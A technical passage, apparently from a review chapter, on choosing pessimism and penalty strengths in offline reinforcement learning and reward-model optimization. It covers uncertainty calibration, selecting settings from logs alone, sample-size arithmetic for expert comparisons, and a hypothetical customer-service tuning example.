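Buckman and colleagues write that the best penalty strength, α, generally lies between the extremes. Their worst-case bound for uncertainty penalties doesn't show this, because it never gets worse as α rises from 0 to 1. Such a bound can rule out too little caution, but only experiments can measure how much ordinary performance is lost to too much caution.

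### How much the setting matters

Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such experiment, reported in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. They trained ten algorithms on 114 logged datasets, trying about 200 combinations of settings for most algorithm-dataset pairs. In 92% of the pairs they analysed, scores varied more between settings than between random seeds. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal, so once a search reaches a good region, many different settings work well.

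The settings that control caution often mattered most. In continuous control tasks, such as moving a robot's joints, the setting most strongly related to the score for ReBRAC, an algorithm of the third family, was the weight on staying close to the data. For CQL, it was a threshold in the conservative penalty. On Atari games, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm tested. The most important setting also changed between tasks, so tuning only the penalty can leave the setting that matters most untuned.

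Omi and colleagues also looked for good defaults by taking the best 10% of runs on each task in a group, finding the median of every setting, and using those medians on tasks outside the group. On a scale where 1 is the average return in the logged data, the typical score of six algorithms was 0.47 with a software library's defaults, 0.70 with the medians, and 0.93 with full tuning on each task. The medians therefore gave half the benefit of tuning without any tests on the new task, provided that someone had already tuned the algorithm on other tasks.

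### Do the uncertainty measures track errors?

The standard early comparison for model-based methods is *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021). It used simulated robots from D4RL, a public collection of logged data, including the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. A D4RL score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert.

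They tested the uncertainty measures on data from policies other than the one that produced the training logs. For a harder test, they trained policies without any penalty and kept those whose simulated returns most exceeded their real ones. They then replayed these policies' actions in the true environment to measure the learned simulator's errors. The table gives the rank correlation between each uncertainty measure and these errors.

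| Uncertainty measure | HalfCheetah, other logged data | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other logged data | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference between two members | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest noise level predicted by any member | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
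| KL divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The better measures ranked errors far more accurately than the uncertainty estimates Gleave and Irving tested on language reward models, which had a correlation with error of at most 0.36. On HalfCheetah, though, the better measures became less reliable on the policies that exploited the simulator.

The ensemble's standard deviation was better at detecting large errors than unfamiliar situations. It was higher for a step with one of the worst 10% of errors than for an ordinary step 90% of the time. For the 10% of steps furthest from the logged data, it was higher 79% of the time. A penalty on ensemble disagreement can therefore let a policy use unfamiliar actions whose results the simulator predicts well, while a penalty for leaving the data would apply to those actions too.

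Lu and colleagues then searched for the best settings on 12 sets of logs. The best λ ranged from 0.21 to 39.08, although MOPO, the method they were improving, had originally been tried with only 1 and 5. Part of this range comes from differences between uncertainty measures, but λ still ranged from 0.99 to 37.28 in the six cases where the ensemble's standard deviation was the best measure. The best length for the simulated runs varied too, and on some tasks long runs with a heavy penalty did best.

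Settings tuned separately for each task averaged 65.2, compared with 34.2 for MOPO. A more realistic test used one set of choices for all tasks and adjusted λ automatically during training to meet a fixed constraint. This averaged 49.0, about halfway between the other two results.

Later work suggests that these results depend heavily on the kind of task. Jackson and colleagues tested MOPO and two other model-based methods on nine sets of logs. All three did worse than plain imitation on every task other than locomotion. Combining MOPO's learned simulator with ReBRAC's policy training beat the older model-based methods on six of the nine sets, so the penalty was only part of the problem. Error bars can also rank errors well and still be far too narrow, as in Singh's robot simulator, and that would change the right λ even on a locomotion task.

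### Choosing a setting from the logs alone

Training with several penalty settings and keeping the policy with the highest estimated value avoids running any policies, but it can fail badly. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Paine, Paduraru and colleagues, 2020) compared 256 policies on each of ten simulated tasks. The policies were trained with three algorithms: one that imitates the logs, one that imitates mainly the actions with high estimated values, and one that only maximizes estimated value. The learned value estimates were too high on every task, and most inflated for the third algorithm, which does not keep the policy close to the data. On tasks with a simulated humanoid, that algorithm could have the highest estimates and the worst actual performance.

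The same bias would affect the choice of penalty strength. A weaker penalty lets the policy move further from the data, where its value is more likely to be overestimated, so choosing the penalty whose policy has the highest estimated value favours penalties that are too weak.

Paine and colleagues got much better results by re-evaluating each policy after training. Their method, fitted Q-evaluation, keeps the policy fixed and learns new values from the same logs, using the action the policy would take next instead of the maximum over actions. The rank correlation with true value was above 0.9 on most tasks for the two algorithms that stay near the logged behaviour, but it remained low on the humanoid tasks for the algorithm that doesn't. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the less cautious policies, which practitioners most need to check.

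Another approach is to choose among the candidate policies pessimistically. *Pessimistic Model Selection for Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2021) calculates a confidence interval for each policy's value and picks the policy with the highest lower limit, which amounts to subtracting a multiple of the error bar from each estimate. On one navigation task with 70 candidates, this method found the best policy, which three ordinary estimates missed. But it needs trustworthy intervals, so the practitioner is again relying on error bars that could be wrong.

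Fitted Q-evaluation has settings of its own, and Paine and colleagues left open how to choose them. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that researchers tune these in the environment too, which defeats the purpose of working offline. It proposes TOReL, which uses only logged data and found settings with high true returns, particularly for ReBRAC. A search that tested policies in the environment needed a lot of interaction to find equally good settings.

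The original workflow is still in use. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) applies it to deciding how long buses should wait at stops, using logs from buses whose waiting times nobody was controlling. In simulation, four of the resulting policies kept buses more evenly spaced than a policy trained by direct interaction, for a given limit on waiting time.

### Scores tuned in the test environment

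Researchers commonly train policies with many settings, run them all in the environment and report the best setting for each task. Most published scores don't come from choosing a setting with logs alone. Jackson and colleagues found that researchers rarely report how many of these test runs they used, and often assume they can do enough to measure every policy accurately. Someone with only logs has to guess a setting and can expect its average result, not the result of the setting that turns out best.

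When Lu and colleagues allowed themselves two setups and counted the better one on each task, their average rose from 49.0 to 57.8. That 8.8-point gain came entirely from knowing which setup to use on each task.

Jackson and colleagues propose reporting scores against the number of test episodes to make this advantage visible. They train 20 policies with settings drawn at random from a fixed range, then repeatedly pick eight of them and simulate a search that runs one noisy episode at a time. After each episode, they record the true average score of the policy that looks best so far.

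More testing sometimes made the choice worse. Some policies, which Jackson and colleagues call distractor policies, had a lower average score than the best ones but a higher maximum. Suppose one policy always scores 82, and five others each score 100 in 30% of episodes and 50 in the rest, for an average of 65. The chance that one of the five worse policies looks best is 83% after one episode of each policy and about 5% after ten.

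Some researchers now limit their tuning. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) calls separate tuning for each data set overly optimistic and uses one configuration for each group of similar tasks. It takes the main pessimism settings from earlier algorithms instead of choosing them by test scores. This is fairer, although the earlier researchers may have tuned them on the same tasks.

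### Adjusting caution state by state

A single penalty strength can be too strict where data are plentiful and too lenient where they are scarce. Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, tries to adapt it to each state. UNIQ builds on implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns a state's value V(s) from logged actions only. A number τ sets how IQL averages over those actions. At τ = 0.5 the value is their ordinary mean. At τ = 0.9 underestimates cost nine times as much as overestimates during training, so the value moves toward the best logged actions. A lower τ is therefore more cautious. IQL uses the same τ everywhere, while UNIQ sets it in four steps:

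1. Train three value models that differ in their random starting points, and take the standard deviation σ(s) of their estimates for each state.
2. Set aside 20% of the logged steps. For each one, compute the one-step error |r + γV(s′) − V(s)|, which is the gap between a state's value and what the next step implies. Let q be the level that 90% of these errors fall below, and update it every 5,000 training steps.
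3. Divide the disagreement by this level to get u(s) = σ(s)/q.
4. Set τ(s) = 0.5 + (τ_max − 0.5)/(1 + exp(5(u(s) − 1))), where τ_max is 0.90 or 0.95.

With τ_max = 0.90, τ is 0.87 for a state with u = 0.5, 0.70 for u = 1 and 0.53 for u = 1.5. UNIQ also subtracts κσ(s′) from the next state's value when it trains the Q-function.

Taking q from held-out data is a form of conformal calibration, but it guarantees only that about 90% of new one-step errors on similar logged steps will be below q. It guarantees nothing about σ(s) in a particular state. Upadhyay describes q as a single scale factor for the whole task, so it can't correct a ranking error. A shared error also has little effect on q, because if every value is 10 too high and γ = 0.99, the quantity inside the one-step error changes by only 0.1. The penalty κσ uses the original disagreement, so dividing by q doesn't correct its scale.

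On nine D4RL data sets, UNIQ averaged 85.2 over three seeds, compared with a published 81.6 for IQL. Upadhyay then varied parts of the method on four of these data sets, using one seed. "Medium" logs come from a partly trained policy, and "medium-replay" logs contain everything recorded while training that policy. Walker2d is another two-legged robot.

| Penalty κ | HalfCheetah medium | Hopper medium | Hopper medium-replay | Walker2d medium | Average |
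|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.7 | 45.4 | 58.1 | 82.5 | 57.7 |
| 0.5 | 45.4 | 47.7 | 47.5 | 77.4 | 54.5 |
| 1.0 | 45.8 | 54.9 | 13.7 | 77.4 | 48.0 |
| 2.0 | 44.5 | 50.1 | 16.7 | 69.8 | 45.3 |
| Chosen per task | 45.8 | 54.9 | 59.3 | 77.4 | 59.4 |

A penalty of 1.0 did reasonably well on Walker2d, scoring 77.4, but scored only 13.7 on Hopper's replay data. With no penalty, the scores were 82.5 on Walker2d and 58.1 on Hopper. Someone who tuned κ only on Walker2d would have had little warning that a penalty of 1.0 would do so badly on Hopper.

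Choosing κ separately for each task beat using no penalty by only 1.7 points on average. That is less than the noise, since another run with κ = 0 and the same seed scored 74.7 on Walker2d instead of 82.5. The gain may not exist. According to the paper, the per-task results use κ = 0 for the replay data and 0.5 elsewhere, but the three scores elsewhere match those for κ = 1.0. With the scores for 0.5 instead, the average would be about 57.5, slightly below the result with no penalty.

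The evidence for rescaling by q is also weaker than it seems. Upadhyay reports that removing it cut the score on Hopper's replay data from 59.3 to 16.1. But the appendix shows that the run without rescaling used κ = 1.0, while the full method used κ = 0. With κ = 1.0 and rescaling, the score was 13.7, so the penalty explains the drop. Averaged over the four tasks at κ = 1.0, rescaling raised the score by 2.8 points, which is again too little to distinguish from noise with one seed.

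Even the disagreement signal added little. A version with a single value model has no disagreement to measure, so it applies no penalty and uses the same τ everywhere. It averaged 59.1, compared with 59.4 for the full method.

How Upadhyay chose κ is also unclear. The main text describes a choice based on returns in held-out logged data, but those logs don't contain the new policy's returns. The appendix instead describes a choice based on the scores in the table, which come from running policies in the environment. UNIQ may still improve on IQL, but the ablation can't show that UNIQ's error bars are the reason. The ablation is better evidence that κ = 1.0 can ruin performance on one task and be tolerable on another.

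### Good scores from wrong rewards

Even a carefully measured high score doesn't prove that a method's error bars were right. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. For many of these agents, they deliberately replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. On several data sets, the policies trained on these wrong rewards did much better than the policy that produced the data, and in a few cases better than policies trained on the true reward.

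This results from both pessimism and the way people collect data. A pessimistic algorithm assigns low values to futures that the logs don't cover, so its policy learns to stay in situations where the logs continue. In the Hopper data, a run ends when the robot falls, so most long runs are successful. A policy that stays within the data for as long as possible therefore learns not to fall, regardless of the reward. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. It goes further than copying logged actions, which can still lead to a state where the logs stop.

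Pessimism doesn't make up for a wrong reward when staying within the data isn't enough to do well. In the HalfCheetah data, every run lasts 1,000 steps whether it is good or bad, and policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. On the Hopper and Walker2d replay data, which contain many different ways of staying upright, they generally did worse than policies trained on the true reward. An accurate reward can therefore matter more when the data is broader.

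Hopper and Walker2d are also among the standard tests for penalty strengths. The two largest weights that Lu and colleagues found, 37.28 and 39.08, were for Hopper data in which longer runs tend to score higher. A heavy penalty could have worked there by keeping the robot upright, even if the error bars were poorly scaled. This can't be the whole explanation, because much smaller weights worked best on Walker2d data with a similar pattern.

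Li and colleagues recommend testing algorithms with three wrong rewards as well as the true one. They summarize the result as J/(J − W), where J is the best achievable return and W is the lowest return from the wrong rewards. If J is 100, the ratio is 5 when W is 80 and 1.25 when W is 20. A high ratio means the data alone can produce a good policy. Before crediting a penalty for a high benchmark score, a researcher can retrain with the same penalty and all rewards set to zero. If the score hardly changes, that task is a poor test of whether the penalty matched the errors in the reward or value estimates.

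## Tuning with few trusted measurements

An engineer who can't test policies in a simulator may have only a few hundred or a few thousand trusted measurements. That is usually enough to find a reasonable pessimism strength, but not to prove it is the best one.

### The procedure

1. Fix the number of measurements and the list of strengths before looking at any results. Someone who tests for a difference after every batch and stops at the first significant one will often be fooled. With five checks at the 5% level, two equally good settings will appear to differ about 14% of the time. The budget also affects which method to use. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) used published results to show that the preferred algorithm depends on how many policies a practitioner can test. Jackson and colleagues count the range of settings as part of the method, so that nobody can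 quietly adjust it for each task.
2. Try a few widely spaced strengths. If errors are normal and each nat of KL divergence has a fixed cost, the net gain follows the same flat-topped curve as a Kelly bettor's growth. With KL coefficients that each triple the last, the best one on the list keeps at least 75% of the attainable gain, as long as the ideal value lies within the range. Doubling instead of tripling raises this to 89%. The multipliers κ and λ have no such guarantee, but their best values vary so much between tasks that a wide range matters more than a fine one.
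3. Include a run with no penalty, and the unchanged reference policy. The run without a penalty shows whether the penalty helps, and the reference shows whether optimization helped at all. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, trained 16 policies on logged data for each of several simulated tasks. In three mazes, the policies did worse on average than random actions. A search among those 16 alone would still have produced a winner.
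4. Compare the policies on the true reward, using the same prompts for each, since choosing by the proxy favours weak penalties.
5. Measure again after the policy has moved. When Bozkurt and colleagues continued training their policies in the live task, some improved, some stalled and some got worse after improving. The same algorithm with the same settings could do well from one starting position and badly from another. Saving earlier versions of the policy makes it possible to go back.

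### How many measurements this takes

Suppose judges compare each policy's responses with the reference's and record how often the policy wins. If two policies have win rates near 50% and judges make n comparisons for each, the difference between the measured win rates has a standard error of √(0.5/n). A test at the 5% significance level detects a true difference 80% of the time if that difference is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). For a gap of δ, this requires

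n = 2.8² × 0.5/δ² ≈ 3.92/δ².

A gap of five percentage points therefore takes about 1,570 comparisons for each policy, and eight policies would take more than 12,000.

| True gap in win rate | Comparisons per policy to detect it | Chance of picking the better policy with 200 comparisons each | Average loss from picking the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9,800 | 66% | 0.7 points |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 84% | 0.8 points |
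| 10 points | 390 | 98% | 0.2 points |
| 20 points | 100 | over 99.9% | under 0.1 points |

Choosing well between two pessimism strengths takes fewer comparisons than reliably detecting a gap between them. With 200 comparisons each, an engineer who must pick one loses less than one point on average by taking the higher-scoring one, whatever the true gap, because the worse strength is unlikely to score higher unless the gap is small. Someone who wants to publish a claim that one strength is better than another needs the larger numbers of comparisons.

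Comparing two policies directly takes fewer comparisons than measuring each against the reference. If one policy wins 55% of the time against the reference and another wins 50%, the usual model of preferences implies that the first also wins 55% of the time against the second. Detecting this difference takes 785 direct comparisons, instead of 1,570 comparisons with the reference for each policy. Because the number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of policies, it makes sense to compare every policy with the reference first and save direct comparisons for the best two.

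For numerical ratings, testing both policies on the same prompts also reduces the number of measurements needed. If the two policies' ratings have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, doing so halves the number of prompts needed.

### The winner's score is too high

The optimizer's curse applies to settings as well as responses. If eight settings are equally good, the one that scores highest will look, on average, about 1.4 standard errors better than it is. With 200 comparisons per setting, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so if all eight policies are only as good as the reference, the highest scorer will typically have a measured win rate of 55%. Even with 1,570 comparisons per setting, its measured win rate would on average be 1.8 points too high.

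If every setting gets the same number of measurements, this affects only whether to use the winner at all. Holding back some prompts and measuring only the winner on them fixes the problem. The same applies to picking the best of many saved versions from one training run.

### When two settings are too close to call

When two settings look equally good, choosing the more cautious one is often sensible, because excess caution can lose only the available gain, whereas the damage from too little is unlimited. A small test can also miss rare failures. If a policy fails badly on one prompt in 500, a test of 200 prompts has a 67% chance of including no failures.

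But settings can look equally good because the test was small. With 200 comparisons per setting, the 95% interval for the difference extends about ten percentage points either way. Someone who picks the more cautious setting unless the difference is significant may be giving up nearly that much.

A milder rule is to choose the bolder setting only if it leads by at least one standard error, which is five points here. If the bolder setting is truly five points better, this rule misses it half the time and loses 2.5 points on average, compared with 0.8 for taking the higher score. If the cautious setting is truly five points better, the rule loses 0.1 points on average instead of 0.8. When both cases are equally likely, the rule is worth using only if a point lost to overoptimization is at least 2.5 times as harmful as a point lost to caution.

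Too much pessimism is probably safer than too little for a medical system that might recommend a dangerous dose. It may be the worse mistake for a system that suggests designs for engineers to test, because a bad design uses up one test and a good one could be very valuable.

The choice also depends on whether the engineer wants to guard against a low return or against regret. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that these two goals can lead to different pessimistic policies. Suppose the reference policy is worth exactly 1, and a new policy is worth somewhere between 0.8 and 3. The reference has the better worst-case return, 1 instead of 0.8. But keeping the reference could mean missing out on as much as 2, while switching could lose at most 0.2, so someone who wants to limit regret should switch.

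### Limits instead of weights

Tuning is easier if the setting means the same thing on every task. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) covers design problems such as finding a protein sequence or a robot's shape from past experiments. The method trains a model to predict each design's score, then improves a design by adjusting it to raise the predicted score. To stop this search from exploiting the model's errors, the method lowers the model's predictions for designs the search finds and raises them for designs in the data.

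A weight α sets how strongly they do this, and its best value depends on the scale of the scores. They therefore replace it with a limit τ:

(average prediction for designs found by the search) − (average prediction for designs in the data) ≤ τ.

Training raises α when the predictions exceed the limit and lowers it when they fall below. Trabucco and colleagues rescale all scores to a standard deviation of 1, so τ = 0.5 means that the predicted scores of designs found by the search may exceed those of the data by at most half a standard deviation on average. They used τ = 0.5 for all four tasks with continuous designs and τ = 2 for all three with discrete ones, such as DNA sequences.

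With these two values, their method had the best average score of the ten compared, 0.985 against 0.852 for the runner-up. But that score is for the best of 128 proposed designs, and finding the best one takes 128 trusted measurements. For the median design, the lead was only 0.590 to 0.574. Choosing the limit still takes judgement, because the two values differ by a factor of four and the experiments supporting them used the true scores. The limit's advantage is that a value that works on one task has a reasonable chance of working on a similar one.

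An engineer can also rule out some settings without testing them by assuming an upper bound on how informative the proxy is, as Kan and Zhou did for the Sharpe ratio. In the normal model, if a reward model picks the better response 70% of the time, the right amount of optimization is at most 0.35 of the plug-in amount. An engineer who is confident that their reward model is no more accurate than that can skip every KL coefficient below 2.9 times the actual harm per nat of KL divergence.

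### Choosing from logged data alone

Sometimes no trusted measurements of a new policy are possible before it goes into use. In *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) prove that picking the best policy from logs is, in the worst case, no easier than estimating how good each one is.

The proof turns any reliable selection method into an evaluation method. Suppose a policy's value is between 0 and 100. The proof adds an imaginary first step that offers a choice between a fixed reward of 50 and running the policy, then uses the selection method to choose. If it chooses the policy, the policy's value is more than 50, and the next reward to try is 75. Ten choices locate the policy's value to within 0.1. Selection therefore can't need much less data than evaluation.

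In the worst case, the number of logged runs needed for evaluation grows roughly as A^(H−1)/ε², where A is the number of possible actions, H is the number of steps and ε is the allowed error. With four actions, each additional step quadruples that number.

Real tasks can be much easier. Fitted Q-evaluation, the method that worked well for Paine and colleagues, needs a manageable amount of data if the logs cover what every candidate policy would do and the value model is flexible enough. Another approach picks the value function with the smallest Bellman error, which measures how far each estimate is from the reward plus the estimated value of what follows. Its own settings can be tuned on ordinary held-out data, but it works reliably only if one of the candidate value functions is nearly correct. A function that is exactly 100 times the true one ranks every action correctly but has a huge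 Bellman error, so the method would instead select a roughly correct function that sometimes ranks the wrong action highest.

Liu and colleagues tested both approaches on logs from two Atari games. The candidates were policies trained by conservative Q-learning with different penalty strengths and training times, so selecting among them was close to the problem of choosing κ. Neither approach consistently beat picking a policy at random. On simpler control tasks, they got good results by shortlisting ten policies with fitted Q-evaluation and choosing among those with Bellman error.

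When a few trusted measurements are also available, the best use of logged data is probably to shortlist candidate policies. Shortlisting reduces the number of candidates, and a ranking mistake matters less if several policies remain.

### Keeping several policies

An engineer can keep several policies with different amounts of caution and choose among them as results arrive, instead of fixing one strength before deployment. Before this was done with logged data, *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Moskovitz, Parker-Holder et al., 2021) explored the idea in agents that learn by acting. Optimism worked better on the simulated HalfCheetah robot, and pessimism worked better on Hopper. The paper's method adds β times the disagreement between two value estimates to their average, where β can be positive or negative. (This β is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) A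 bandit algorithm, which tries several options and gradually favours those that give better results, adjusts β during training. In the paper's experiments, this beat methods with a fixed degree of optimism.

*Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) goes further and lets a policy change its behaviour within a single attempt. Suppose a driver's logs contain many trips on main roads and only a few on a side street that may be faster. A pessimistic policy always takes the main road, while an adaptive one tries the side street and turns back if it is blocked. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy that can't adapt, however cautious, can be far worse than one that can.

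Ghosh and colleagues train an ensemble of value functions and give less weight to members whose predictions turn out wrong during the attempt. On new mazes their method succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 75% for a conservative version, a difference within the noise. With fewer training mazes the gap was larger, 31% to 23%. Gains on the standard D4RL tasks were small, which they attribute to a lack of clearly different strategies to choose between. The approach also depends on mistakes being reversible, and a company can't take back a message it has sent to a customer.

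*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the clearest recent evidence that the right amount of caution depends on the task. It trained pools of policies in a simulator learned from logs, then took the most optimistic and the most pessimistic policy from each pool. Both continued learning for 100,000 steps, either on the original task or on a new version with stronger gravity, more friction, added noise and a changed reward. The table gives their D4RL scores.

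| Training logs | Same task, optimistic | Same task, pessimistic | New task, optimistic | New task, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random actions | 48.4 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 12.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 56.2 | 85.9 | 54.5 | 53.0 |
| Hopper, random actions | 45.7 | 100.6 | 74.2 | 31.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 78.6 | 102.2 | 86.5 | 37.7 |
| Average | 57.2 | 86.2 | 68.2 | 33.8 |

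The pessimistic policy won every comparison on the original tasks and lost every one on the new tasks, although one of those losses was by only 1.5 points. The suggested explanation, that optimism helps a policy explore beyond the logs, could explain why the optimistic policies won on the new tasks. It doesn't explain why three of the four optimistic policies scored higher there than on the original tasks, which should have been easier. The result applies to policies that keep learning, since a policy that stays fixed after deployment gains nothing from exploring.

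The same study used this finding to build a method called HiP3. It runs each of up to 100 policies once on the new task, keeps the best five, and uses a bandit algorithm to pick one of them at every step according to the current situation. Over 12 new tasks, HiP3 averaged 77.3, compared with 64.0 for a version with one policy. However, the 100,000-step budget excludes the initial trials, which could take up to 50,000 steps. Ranking the policies by fitted Q-evaluation instead avoids these trials, and on four of the tasks it lowered the average only from 82.1 to 78.4.

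A simpler pool of five policies, each trained at a different fixed trade-off between reward and uncertainty, did much worse. It averaged 62.6 on those four tasks, below the single policy's 73.7. Each policy in the pool got only a fifth of the training, so an engineer who splits a fixed training budget among several strengths of pessimism may get several weak policies.

HiP3's performance also fell before it improved. In 24 runs on eight tasks, it took a median of 12,000 steps to return to its initial performance, and the slowest run took 38,000. The study suggests keeping the original policy as a fallback during this period.

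Bozkurt and colleagues divide a limited budget between measuring policies and improving them. In each round, their method trains one policy for 4,000 steps and tests it for 1,000. It then fits a straight line to that policy's recent results to forecast the next few rounds, with a margin of error. The method next trains the policy whose forecast needs the fewest margins of error to reach the best result so far. A policy can therefore get more training either because it is improving steadily or because its results are hard to predict.

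On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the best result possible in hindsight, this method averaged 82.3. Dividing the budget equally among all 16 policies averaged 63.1, and using it all on one randomly chosen policy averaged 64.3. A sensible shortlist might have narrowed the gap. The method did worst on tasks where no policy improved for a long time, because it used up the budget trying each of them.

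### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a company wants to train a language model to answer customers' questions. It has five reward models and can pay experts for 2,000 judgements.

The company starts with an audit in which two experts each rate the same 120 responses, for a total of 240 judgements. Some responses come from the reference policy and the others from a short trial of reinforcement learning. After putting the scores on a common scale and allowing for noise in the experts' ratings, the company sorts the responses into three equal groups by the size of their error bars.

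| Average stated error bar | Standard deviation of actual errors |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 |

The error bars rank the errors correctly but are about half as wide as they should be, so κ = 2 would subtract roughly one true error bar. Over all 120 responses, the errors have a standard deviation of about 1, and so does the true quality of the reference policy's responses. The fractional Kelly rule therefore gives one half. The company thinks each nat of divergence lowers quality by about 0.05 points, so it doubles this and sets the KL coefficient to 0.1.

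Next, it trains policies with κ = 0, 0.7, 2 and 6. Experts compare each policy with the reference on the same 200 prompts, which takes another 800 judgements.

| κ | Win rate predicted by the reward models | Measured win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 54% |
| 0.7 | 76% | 61% |
| 2 | 70% | 64% |
| 6 | 56% | 55% |

Without a penalty, the policy is barely distinguishable from the reference, despite its high predicted win rate. With κ = 6, the predicted win rate is accurate, but the policy improves little. The two policies with intermediate penalties are too close to rank, so experts compare them directly on 400 new prompts. The policy with κ = 2 wins 51% of the time, plus or minus five points.

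The company chooses κ = 2 because it worries more about bad answers than about missing slightly better ones. If it expected customers' questions to change soon and could continue training on trusted feedback, it would have a reason to keep the κ = 0.7 policy as well.

On 300 more prompts, the chosen policy wins 61% of the time against the reference. This is a better estimate than the original 64%, which was biased upward because it was selected as the highest of four. The company then trains the policy for twice as long and compares the new version with the old one on 200 prompts. The reward models predict that the new version will win 60% of the time, but it wins only 47%. The company keeps the old version, having used 1,940 judgements.

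Suppose the win rates measured in the first round had instead been 44%, 45%, 47% and 46%, with predictions far above 50% at every κ. No penalty strength beats the reference, and a larger penalty doesn't bring the predictions closer to the measurements. Staff read the losing responses and find that many promise refunds the company doesn't offer. All five reward models give these promises similarly high scores, so the error bars are narrow where the errors are largest.

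Trying κ = 1 or κ = 4 would waste judgements, because the reward models share this error. The company should use most of its remaining 960 judgements to label responses from the optimized policies, including many with false promises, then retrain the reward models and repeat the audit before choosing κ again.
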